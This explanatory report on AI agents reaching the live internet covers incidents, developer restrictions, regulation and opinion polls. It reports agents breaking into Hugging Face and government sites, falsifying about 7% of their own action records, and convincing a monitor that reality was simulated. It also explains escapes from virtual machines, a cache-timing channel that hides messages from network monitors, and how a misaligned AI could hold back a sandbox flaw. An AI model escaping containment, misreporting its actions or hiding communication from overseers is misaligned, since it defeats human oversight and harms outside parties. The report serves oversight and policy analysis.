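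The tests were also unusual in that they encouraged hacking, some set impossible tasks, and the models ran without the safeguards that customers get. OpenAI claims that the safeguards in its products would have flagged the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. Anthropic tested its own safeguards and found that one set of classifiers would have blocked the first three break-ins. If faulty test setups fully explain the incidents, developers can fix the problem by checking their connections, repairing their tests and leaving the monitors on. Both companies have since tightened their controls and paused some work.

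Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, is much more worried. She calls the attack "a major warning shot" in a post written in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, and thinks it might be the last one we get. A commenter on her post suggested a simpler explanation, that the system may be trying very hard to complete its task and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator can all help it do so.

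I don't think the simpler explanation is more comforting, because it is very close to Omohundro and Bostrom's argument about instrumental goals. The two sides can agree about what happened at Hugging Face, but they disagree about whether developers can remove the tendency before they build a system much better at acting on it.

A more capable system with the same disposition would probably be harder to catch. OpenAI's agents left a message board of about 1.2 million entries that investigators could read. The agents quarrelled, duplicated each other's work and planned around a check that didn't exist. They also learned to falsify parts of the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the records the investigators collected contained falsifications. The investigators noticed only small, obvious tests of this kind, but couldn't rule out that they had missed subtler ones.

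One of Anthropic's newer monitors reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. Anthropic found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, even though the model was not trying to hide, because the model's reasoning convinced the monitor that the environment was simulated. This kind of monitoring is unreliable if the same argument can mislead both the model and the monitor.

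The disposition may change, however. In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning. This is progress if it holds outside the simulation. But the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so we can't tell from this test what they would do on the real internet. Anthropic also couldn't find a single cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, so it has limited grounds for predicting whether a future model will have the same fault.

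The break-ins by Anthropic's models are a good argument for keeping a model offline during tests, since the models used an internet connection that was already available. But deciding to keep agents offline isn't always enough, since OpenAI had made that decision and its agents reached the internet anyway.

### Uneventful runs and unnoticed cases

Nobody can say how often agents misbehave online, because nobody knows how many comparable runs went well. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs and found break-ins in six of them, or about one in 23,500. But the search counted every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access. If only a few hundred had a live connection and a reason to use it, the rate among those runs would be far higher.

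The Hugging Face attack has the same problem. The roughly 700 attackers were at most a few percent of the tens of thousands of agents, but more than nine in ten of those active on the message board during the attack. The other agents may have been better behaved, or they may never have come across the board. Calculating a rate for the Philadelphia tip would require knowing how many forms Claude came across during the same process and left alone.

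In August, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records of model activity. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the four known break-ins again and nothing else as severe. This is somewhat reassuring about undetected catastrophes in Anthropic's own records, although the search relied on Claude to judge Claude's behaviour. Dividing four by 481 million would not give a meaningful rate of break-ins, because most of the records showed no sign of internet access.

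Outsiders have been able to check little of this. Wijk and colleagues took no payment and had six days at OpenAI's offices, where they got more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, agreed seven questions with them in advance, and could remove non-public information from their report. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between July 7 and 13, which excludes the behaviour that began in May. The investigators give June 26 as the official start of the period, but nearly all their data came from the week of July 7. They couldn't run the internal model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved.

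The investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of it to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and adopting the attackers' point of view, and they admit that they might not have noticed if it had lied to them.

METR has called for deeper investigations. The Decoder thinks they should establish, among other things, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which training caused the behaviour, and whether the developer's remedies would work. The investigation at OpenAI covered none of these questions. METR has more freedom under its agreement with Anthropic. It gets at least eight weeks and access to transcripts from outside the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it.

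Some incidents have probably gone undetected. An expert interviewed by Reuters and cited by Mint suspects that leading AI companies have had others that they didn't detect or didn't disclose. He gave no examples, but the way the known cases came to light supports his suspicion. Anthropic started looking for break-ins only after OpenAI had announced one, and it found its oldest case last. The expert also expects such problems to get worse as models improve.

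## What developers and governments have decided about internet access

The leading AI developers spent several years giving their models more access to the internet, and in the autumn of 2026 two of them withdrew some of it. Developers base these decisions partly on inside knowledge of their models. But they also earn revenue from connected products, which gives them a reason to allow access, and face pressure from politicians and the press, which gives them a reason to choose restrictions that look good.

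### From reading pages to filling in forms

In December 2021, Reiichiro Nakano and colleagues at OpenAI published *WebGPT*, a paper about a version of GPT-3 that answered questions by searching the web. The model had live access in both training and use so that it could give up-to-date answers. Nakano and colleagues warned that a similar model that could also fill in forms might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer. If the edit earned a better score, training would reinforce the behavior, even though no human had demonstrated it.

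"WebGPT: Browser-assisted question-answering with human feedback" described the risk from WebGPT itself as very low. The model could only send queries to Bing and follow existing links, and it seemed far too weak to gain wider access by itself. But the paper added that the burden of proving web access safe should grow with a model's capabilities, even during training. OpenAI's decision of October 2026 comes close to applying that rule, though only after its agents had broken into another company.

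ChatGPT couldn't browse when it first appeared. OpenAI gave some users a browsing plugin in March 2023, mainly because a model's training data go out of date. The plugin could fetch pages but not submit forms, which OpenAI considered riskier. That summer the company switched browsing off for almost three months because ChatGPT could use it to reproduce paywalled articles, a concern about publishers' rights rather than about losing control of an AI.

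In October 2024, Anthropic released a trial version of Claude that could operate a computer. It said it was doing so early because its models weren't yet capable of catastrophic harm, and it preferred to find the safety problems before the stakes rose. For safety reasons, Anthropic had kept the model off the internet while it learned the skill, training it on simple programs such as a calculator and a text editor. Training a model offline before letting it act online therefore dates back to at least 2024. Anthropic didn't give Claude web search until March 2025, when it promised more current answers, with citations that users could check.

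In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse, fill in forms and carry out long tasks for a user. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality* says the company trained it on hundreds of thousands of virtual machines. The trainers gave the model tools and difficult tasks without telling it when to use each tool, and rewarded it according to the result. This method produces capable agents efficiently, but it also rewards any shortcut that the grader misses, such as the Wikipedia edit Nakano and colleagues had imagined. OpenAI advised against using the agent for critical tasks.

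OpenAI had ruled out form-filling for its plugin, but little more than two years later it had become a selling point. The developers justified these steps partly by saying that access was useful and partly by saying that the models were still limited, but the models were becoming less limited.

### The summer pauses

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on July 23, the day it found signs that Claude had reached the internet during some of them. It also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. By the end of August most of the training had resumed, but some environments still needed human review.

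Anthropic then set a new default for cyber evaluations, both its own and those of its outside partners. The model runs in a hardened sandbox without internet access, and the only connection allowed is to the interface that the test software uses to exchange text with the model. Before a test begins, evaluators should check this setup and have the model try to escape from it. They should also confirm that the task has a solution.

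Anthropic also advises evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If somebody leaves a connection open by mistake, the instruction still applies, but the statement becomes false, and a model that notices has to guess what else about the exercise is false. Claude had received a false statement of this kind before the July break-ins, and Anthropic thinks the statement may have made the model doubt that the systems it saw were real.

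Evaluators can still ask for an exception. For unreleased models, Anthropic will work with them to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run in which the model exceeds its permitted scope.

In response to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, on the latest models it intended to release. That pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. The attack was only part of the reason. OpenAI also had preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability under the company's own rules.

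OpenAI admitted that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring alone takes about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. OpenAI didn't say how much the delays cost, so outsiders can't tell how much it gave up.

Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that both companies were slowing or pausing some of their work, "but neither is stopping". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, hinted at why in an August press briefing. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, he said it was urgent to prepare for the same kind of development outside OpenAI. A developer has a reason to keep its own pauses short if it expects others to build similar systems soon.

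### The October restrictions

Anthropic's restriction of October 9 covered much more than hacking tests, because the latest incidents had come from ordinary work such as filling in forms. The company cut live internet access across its internal evaluations and discontinued some public evaluations or moved them offline. The Tribune reports that Anthropic's new tools for blocking unsafe behaviour stopped all the reported cases when the company tested them. Passing that test is a minimum requirement, since Anthropic already knew what those cases looked like, and the tools might still miss a method that no model has tried yet.

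OpenAI's October 23 announcement described its second attempt to keep its models off the internet, after the first had failed. According to the company's account, reproduced by ETV Bharat, the models were already using an offline copy of the web when one of them got out of it on September 20. OpenAI then stopped frontier training, strengthened its defences and resumed training on October 1.

During the pause, OpenAI had its most capable hacking models attack its own research environment. *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the models used hundreds of billions of tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. OpenAI had kept a few outside connections for measuring performance, keeping logs and checking identities. According to Business Standard, the models found flaws in "almost every one of these services"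 that gave them limited forms of internet access.

Some agents also escaped from the virtual machines meant to confine them. Others found a way to send messages between machines without using a network, so a developer who only watches network traffic would not see them. A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. If two programs share the processor, one can change what is in the cache, and the other can detect the change by measuring how long its own data take to load. A slow load can stand for 1 and a fast one for 0, so the first program can slowly send the second a message.

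OpenAI says the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding from its monitors. It repaired the flaws and sent fixes to open-source projects such as the Linux kernel. It now requires attacks of this kind before it decides whether frontier training can proceed safely. It also acknowledges, as Kitson reports, that more powerful models may find weaknesses nobody knows about yet.

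This method would be harder to apply to a superhuman AI, because the attackers are useful only if they are at least as good at finding flaws as the model behind the barrier. The obvious candidate for the attacker is the superhuman AI itself, and Anthropic already recommends that a model test its own sandbox. But a misaligned AI could report most of the flaws and keep one for later, and the developer would have no stronger system to check its report.

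### An offline copy as a compromise

IANS's *Rogue AI threat* reports that OpenAI considers the live internet useful for teaching models to browse, but says it also gives a capable, misaligned agent the chance to affect systems beyond the company's control. The offline copy is meant to keep most of that usefulness by letting models practise searching and use browsers, other applications and coding tools without connecting to anyone's website.

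OpenAI says it can do without the live internet for training and "most evaluation", which implies that some evaluation does need it. The earlier experiments with small research agents gave conflicting results about training, and OpenAI hasn't published a comparison for its own models. The company has an interest in saying that its restriction does little damage to its products. But it would also lose a lot if it were wrong, because it is relying on this claim for its most advanced models.

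Stored pages also don't respond to what a model does. A model can read a saved copy of an airline's website, but to practise buying a ticket it needs an imitation site that takes the order. OpenAI uses simulated online environments as well as stored pages, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom. Training a model entirely on an imitation web, where no form ever reaches a real person, might make it more likely to mistake the real internet for a simulation. In Anthropic's break-ins, Mythos 5 kept finding reasons to believe that the real internet was a simulation. No developer seems to have published a test of whether such training makes this mistake more likely.

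People inside the industry had warned that isolation would be hard. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that physically separating data centres from the internet would mean moving research teams to the data centres, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted that the gain in safety would justify the burden, especially for a company that did it alone. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer complained in September that nearly all his posts drew five to ten comments asking why the company didn't just unplug its models. He said that training needs many different tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build and change the training environments. According to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, he still considered the problem tractable.

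OpenAI blocked the models' path to the live internet but left the data centre connected, a less drastic step than the separation Adler described. Adler's estimate of the burden may be right, but the flaws in almost every remaining service are a good argument for physical separation if the model is capable enough.

His point about acting alone is partly about competition. A company that slows its own research may fall behind without making its rivals any safer, though it still prevents the damage its own agents would have done. Anthropic accepts that one company's restraint isn't enough, and says the world would benefit if the industry adopted a lawful, verifiable way to coordinate its pace. A shared rule on internet access during training could be part of that, but it would be hard to verify because an inspector would have to find every connection, and OpenAI missed one in its own network.

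### Why customers' models still browse

Both companies' released products can still use the web. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains the difference by noting that a model in development may not have finished its safety and alignment training. Released models also have their safeguards on. Anthropic adds that cyber evaluations are unusually likely to go wrong because they reward persistence in getting around obstacles and evaluators run them many thousands of times.

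OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, sets out a different main safeguard for each stage of a model's development and use. The company relies on containment during research, on alignment tests and close monitoring when its own staff use the model, and on protections against misuse and misalignment once customers have it. This is sensible if the later safeguards work about as well as the containment they replace. A fully trained model with working monitors may well be safer online than an unfinished one.

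The incidents only partly support this defence. Customers had been using Claude Haiku 4.5 for about nine months when it sent the false murder tip, so unfinished training can't explain that case. The task didn't involve hacking either. Anthropic has said that alignment training alone may not be enough to prevent such actions, so it wants several layers of protection.

We would also expect companies following their commercial interests to treat training and products differently, since nobody pays for a model in training to visit a live website. The October decisions are therefore weaker evidence than they seem of how large the developers think the risk is. If OpenAI is right that training loses almost nothing offline, then by the break-even rule even a tiny risk would justify cutting off access. Leaving products online is weak evidence that the risk there is small, because the company gets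 the revenue while a police department or a website's owner bears some of the harm.

Decisions to give up a profitable product are more informative. Grande (2026) reports that on November 30 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI each called for tighter rules on advanced AI and pointed to their own decisions to pause the testing and release of models that didn't meet their safety standards. Delaying a release costs a company money. But these decisions concerned whole models, so they aren't evidence of how much revenue either company would give up to keep a released model off the internet.

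### The conditions for going back online

OpenAI will keep frontier training offline until improvements in its safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget noted that the company didn't say what those improvements would be. Anthropic will keep its restriction until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. Neither condition includes a number, a deadline or an outside judge, so each company can decide for itself when it has met its condition.

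A developer could set a more specific condition by promising to restore access only after showing that its agents take an unauthorised action in fewer than one run in 10,000, on realistic tasks chosen by an outside evaluator. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 independent runs without a failure. That is practical for a large company, since Anthropic's first search for break-ins covered more than 140,000 runs. The runs could use a simulated web at first, and then the live one under close supervision.

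A superhuman AI might still recognise the evaluation, but if a developer had published its condition for internet access, it couldn't relax the standard under pressure from a rival without anybody noticing. Companies might object that they don't yet know which safeguards will work and don't want to commit to the wrong test. That is a weak reason not to publish a condition, because they could revise it later.

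Neither company appears to have restored live access by early December. OpenAI said in its November post that it was still training its frontier models without the live internet. Anthropic doesn't seem to have announced any change to its October restriction, though a company could make a limited exception without announcing it.

### What governments have required

No law in the United States or the European Union appears to specifically regulate an AI's internet access. Laws against hacking prohibit some of what an agent might do online, but they don't determine whether a developer may connect it to the internet.

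The White House has come closest to intervening directly. IANS reports that it directed AI firms to secure their systems, prompted by Anthropic's disclosure of incidents including unintended actions by its models on US government websites. IANS doesn't give the directive's terms, so it is unclear whether it covers internet access or is binding, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Anthropic had briefed the White House on the incidents and notified the agencies whose websites its models had used.

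In late September, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed an accord on superintelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An auditor could in principle check whether a model that is supposed to be offline really is, but the company would still decide whether to take it offline.

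Congress may go further in 2027, after Democrats won majorities in both houses in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes several plans. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI. The new version would expand safety incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. House members from both parties have also formed an AI safety caucus, which intends to assess the causes of AI incidents as they happen and advise Congress on how to respond.

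None of these proposals, as Lau and colleagues describe them, would determine which models may go online. Compulsory reporting could still improve such decisions, because a regulator that received every report could compare developers and notice patterns that no single company can see. The regulator still wouldn't receive reports of incidents that developers had missed.

The Leadership Now Project, a business group, wants the government to have the authority to halt deployment of AI models that pose a catastrophic risk. If deployment means release to customers, that authority would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face attack.

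The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents, and protect the models with adequate cybersecurity. When regulators decide whether a model belongs in this group, they can consider how autonomous it is and which tools it can use. The Act's voluntary code of practice lists loss of control among the risks developers should assess. A developer that connected a very capable agent to the live internet would therefore have to consider the connection in its risk assessment, but the Act sets no level of capability above which a model must stay offline.

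It is less clear how far these duties apply before release. The Act covers systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use. But it exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, unless the testing happens in real-world conditions. An evaluation that deliberately sends an agent to live websites might count as real-world testing. It is harder to say what the Act requires of a developer whose agent was supposed to be offline but reached the internet.

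## Public opinion and the way the debate is framed

Any law on internet access would need public support, but most people have probably met the question only in a much simpler form. The Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, the January 2021 press release that announced the impossibility theorem, is typical. There, the question is whether an AI with more than human intelligence, connected to the internet, would cure cancer, bring about world peace and prevent a climate disaster, or "destroy humanity and take over the Earth".

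### Cure cancer or destroy humanity

Whether a connected AI could replace every existing program and take control of every machine online is one of the main points in dispute. Framing the debate around an AI with that much power largely settles the answer, because readers are left to consider only the AI's goals, and nobody would connect it without being certain of them.

The headline also claims much more than the paper. Alfonseca and colleagues proved that no single program can determine, for every possible program, whether it would harm humans. The press release states this narrower result near the end, after telling readers that controlling a superintelligent AI is "fundamentally impossible".

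Iyad Rahwan, a co-author of the paper, says in the release that a program meant to contain the AI might never finish its analysis. People watching the program couldn't tell whether it was still analyzing or had stopped to contain a dangerous AI, so he calls it unusable. Like the proof itself, this problem matters only to a developer who needs an answer in every case.

The Max Planck Society adds that we may not know when a superintelligent machine has arrived, because deciding whether a machine is more intelligent than humans is a similar problem. Here too, the theorem rules out a method that works for every machine, but people can still test a particular machine against experts, as they do now.

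The release also says that the AI could be walled off from the internet, but that this would make it much less powerful. That sentence covers most of the dilemma of isolation, though it is less memorable than the release's opening.

Mind Matters' *Would Super AI Cure Cancer — or Destroy the Earth?* takes its headline from the opening. It credits the scientists with showing that we can't know which of the two would happen, a broader claim than the paper or the release makes. The article is sceptical of the scenario. It argues that much of human thought is not computable, that computers lack common sense and creativity, and that AI wins at chess only because the rules of chess are all there is to know about it. It concludes that if the world is destroyed, a supercomputer probably won't be to blame.

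Philosophers haven't settled whether human thought is computable, but an AI might outdo us without thinking as we do. The mathematical proofs of 2026 also make it harder to argue that AI succeeds only in narrow settings like board games. If Mind Matters is still right that machines lack creativity, they wouldn't pose the danger, but they would also be unlikely to find a cure for cancer.

### What the two outcomes leave out

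An AI could cure cancer and later destroy humanity, or do neither, and people seem to realise this when pollsters ask about each outcome separately. In October 2025, YouGov polled 1,770 American adults for Yahoo on how likely they thought several statements about AI were. According to Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things*, 60% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would help solve problems "like curing cancer and stopping climate change", and 53% thought the same of "AI will destroy humanity". These add up to 113%, so at least 13% of respondents must have called both likely.

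The word "connected" is ambiguous too. It could mean that the AI reads live web pages or that it runs code on an open network, and someone could sensibly accept the first and refuse the second. The question also implies that refusing the connection means giving up the cure, because it leaves out the isolated AI, which is the next-best option in the break-even rule.

The question also gives no probabilities, although the right decision would probably be different if the chance of catastrophe were one in two rather than one in a million. It doesn't mention time either, although a developer could connect the AI in stages or wait for better safeguards. In the first sentence "someone" programs the AI, and in the next it is already online, with no mention of who connected it.

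### The words that each side uses

Enthusiasts tend to describe the benefits in detail and leave the risks vague. In 2023, Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* summed up their promises as cures for diseases, better clean energy, higher productivity that might relieve global poverty, and an edge over China. The last promise also implies a comparison with a world in which China gets superintelligence first. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist quoted by Vox, objected that people say we must be careful with such an AI when they could say we don't need it.

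Campaigners for a ban often mention only one outcome, as in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns against the race to build superhuman AI, was more careful in October 2025. It called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports doing so. Senator Bernie Sanders, who has also proposed a ban, talks more about who decides. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes his complaint that "a handful of the richest people in the world" have made virtually all the decisions.

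Neither enthusiasts for superhuman AI nor people who oppose building it have much reason to discuss how much internet access it should have. Enthusiasts usually assume it will be connected, and opponents don't need to decide how to connect a system they don't want built.

By the autumn of 2026, the press had settled on the word "rogue". Mint wrote that Anthropic's agents "go rogue" in an article about, among other things, the government forms they had submitted. Scientific American used "went rogue again" as the headline of an article explaining that the agents had used the access AISI had given them. The word implies that an agent has stopped obeying, which describes OpenAI's agents, many of which knew they were breaking the rules, much better than it describes Claude Haiku 4.5 inventing an example for a web form. The word also draws attention to the AI and away from whoever left the connection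 open.

The companies' own terms understate what happened. Anthropic reported on "unintended model actions", and OpenAI called a break-in by hundreds of agents "the Hugging Face incident". A reader who saw only those phrases might picture a software fault.

A third vocabulary comes from films. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), which reports on a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who brought up *The Terminator* and its killer robots. "People relate to that," he said, but his main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job. In the poll, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, though they may have meant quite different things by "control".

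### How many people expect a catastrophe

In mid-September 2026, the research firm Public First asked 2,064 American adults for Politico how large a risk AI posed to humanity. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. These add up to the 63% who, according to a Common Dreams headline, "fear AI could end humanity". The headline of Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) makes a stronger claim. But "moderate" was the most common of the three answers, and people can see a moderate risk without being terrified. The other two groups make up 37% of respondents, which is not a majority.

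Two more polls followed within weeks. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, covered 1,202 people, according to Cumhuriyet's *Ankete göre ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığı tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor*, a Turkish news report. Ipsos ran the second in October for ABC News and the Washington Post, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

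| Pollster and date | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, October 2025 | How likely it is that AI will destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| Public First, September 2026 | How large the risk is that AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | How concerned they are that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
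| Ipsos, October 2026 | How high the risk of human extinction is from the growth of AI | 33% high risk |

A campaigner could accurately quote 73% from this table and a sceptic 33%, because the pollsters asked about different things. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might well be "somewhat concerned" about it but wouldn't call it likely.

Answers about concern may also reflect people's overall feeling about AI. In March, Quinnipiac asked 1,397 adults by telephone, "How concerned are you about AI", and 38% said they were very concerned (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The same share said in September that they were very concerned about human survival.

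Asking people separately how likely and how severe harm from AI would be gives a clearer picture than asking how worried they are. GovAI's *Appendix B* contains the questionnaire for a 2019 report on American attitudes. In it, 573 people rated how likely AI was to cause widespread harm within ten years, with each answer tied to a percentage range, and separately rated how severe the harm would be. About 28% put the likelihood at 60% or more, and 15% expected the harm to be catastrophic. These answers are old, and "widespread harm" includes damage to the economy.

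The summer's break-ins seem to have changed general opinion very little. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives had already risen from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March, and it was 53% in September. People may have considered the break-ins serious without changing their expectations of how AI would affect their own lives.

### How the alternatives change the answer

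The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that works for stricter regulation of AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in the United States on June 10 and 11, 2026, and asked them to choose between pairs of policies. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that when the choice was between no regulation and a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When the choice was between the ban and mandatory safety standards, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the standards.

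A campaigner for a ban could truthfully report that voters want one by almost four to one, and an opponent could truthfully report that they reject it by three to one. AIPI interprets the results more as a rejection of the unregulated option than as a call for prohibition, which seems right. However, the standards in its question were an attractive alternative because they would explicitly stop AI from evading human control, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee for a superhuman system.

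AIPI repeated the comparison for local data centres, this time wording the ban identically in both pairs. Support for the ban was 57% when the alternative was a data centre with no special rules for AI, and 38% when the alternative came with safeguards. Changing only the alternative therefore lowered support for the ban by 19 percentage points.

Poll results also depend on how many options people are given. Politico's poll offered two, and 48% wanted to pause AI development while 31% wanted to continue. Quinnipiac's September poll offered four, and only 30% wanted to stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, while 47% wanted to slow down. Many people who choose a pause when the only alternative is to continue would apparently prefer a slowdown.

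CBS and YouGov found much the same when they interviewed 2,051 adults from September 16 to 18. Very few wanted to stop AI completely, partly because they hoped for medical discoveries, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Most wanted to slow its development, but most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, which is hard to do while slowing down. That same month, Reuters and Ipsos asked 1,277 adults whether safe and responsible development or staying ahead of the rest of the world was more important. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 73% chose safe and responsible development and 23% chose staying ahead.

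Forcing a choice can also produce opinions that people barely hold. In the ABC poll, 57% said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good, so nearly everybody took a side. In the Reuters poll a few weeks earlier, 39% called its impact negative and 11% called it positive, while the other half were unsure or didn't answer. Ipsos conducted both polls, and opinion is unlikely to have changed that much between them. The question in the Max Planck press release also offers only two outcomes, which makes it just as hard to express doubt.

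Question format may also explain why two polls on the November elections seem to disagree. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, found that AI drove 1% of votes and came last among the options, according to Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. A voter may care a lot about AI and still name the cost of living as the main reason for a vote. Politicians who want to know whether limits on AI would win them votes could draw opposite conclusions from these two polls.

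### A survey about superhuman AI

Most of these polls asked about AI in general. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) commissioned one of the few specifically about superhuman AI, for which the firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025. The main result, reported in FLI's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), is that 64% think nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. FLI published the result three days before its call for a prohibition, which set a similar condition.

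The 64% of people who oppose developing superhuman AI for now fall into two groups. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 30% said that it should never be developed, which leaves about 34% who would accept it after proof of safety. The two groups would disagree once a developer produced convincing evidence that it was safe.

Before answering, people read a description of superhuman AI that was close to Bostrom's definition and mentioned both enormous benefits and extreme risks. It also included the claims that such systems could "outmaneuver human organizations" and that many researchers think superhuman AI could follow within months or even weeks of AI that matches human experts. Without those two claims, the majority might have been smaller. The description didn't specify whether the AI would be online, so each person had to imagine that for themselves.

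Respondents then rated possible reasons for and against building superhuman AI. About two-thirds (67%) said that solving all major scientific challenges was a good reason to build it, and 66% said that possible human extinction was a good reason not to. Although about as many people accepted the reason for as the reason against, most respondents still wanted to wait or never build it.

Surprisingly, 23% called possible extinction a bad reason not to develop the technology. Some probably thought extinction too unlikely to worry about, and others may have misread the double negative.

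FLI also reports that people who know more about AI want tighter safeguards. Bryson Gillette measured knowledge by asking what AI could already do, and counted "deceive humans" and "act to prevent its own shutdown" as correct answers. People who believe AI can do these things have a reason to worry, so the choice of questions may explain part of the link. Among respondents who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development. That group must have been small, but the result suggests the opposite pattern, and FLI left it out of its summary.

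Respondents to the same survey preferred to have international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI, rather than the companies building it. Voters polled by AIPI preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. Polls by campaigners and by news organisations agree fairly well on this point. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of people had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. That distrust is a reason to give somebody else a say over internet access, whatever the right level of access is.

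### Experiments on wording

Comparing different polls can't fully isolate the effect of wording, because the samples and dates also differ. An experiment can, by randomly assigning people to different versions. For its 2019 report, GovAI showed each of about 2,000 people one of three statements, which said that AI, robots, or both require careful management. Agreement was 84% for AI, 82% for robots and 82% for both. The difference is small enough to be chance, so mentioning robots evidently didn't make people much more cautious.

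Another of its experiments found a larger effect. When asked which everyday technologies use AI, 36% of people picked Google Search, compared with 52% when the question was about automation. People asked about "AI" may therefore leave out tools they use every day and think of something more exotic.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the common complaint that news headlines about AI catastrophe distract people from harm AI is already doing, such as spreading bias. Across the three experiments in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), 10,800 participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms, or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms. People were already much more worried about immediate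 harms than about catastrophe.

This is good evidence against the complaint, at least for people who read a few headlines and answer straight away. It doesn't show the effect of reading articles about "rogue AI" for months. It also measured only how worried people were, and legislators who are equally worried about two problems may still have time for only one bill.

### What experts expect

Experts' estimates also vary with the wording of the question. In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

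About 68% of the same researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. Most of the pessimists also saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely good outcome. These estimates are more useful than answers like "cure cancer" or "destroy humanity" because a developer could put the numbers into a model.

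The 2023 answers predate all the agents in the 2026 incidents. More recent warnings mostly come from individuals. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10%, according to The Straits Times. He knows the current models far better than most respondents did in 2023, but people who are alarmed are more likely to speak out than people who aren't.

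All of these cover AI as a whole, not the risk that internet access adds, and so does the survey estimate that Acemoglu and Lensman used.

### The missing question about internet access

No pollster seems to have published a question on whether an AI, superhuman or otherwise, should have internet access. The closest was a question in the ABC poll about AI hacking secure computer systems. 73% of respondents saw a high risk of this, more than twice as many as saw a high risk of extinction. Hacking is the danger most closely tied to internet access, but the result doesn't show whether people would give up an AI's useful work online to reduce that danger.

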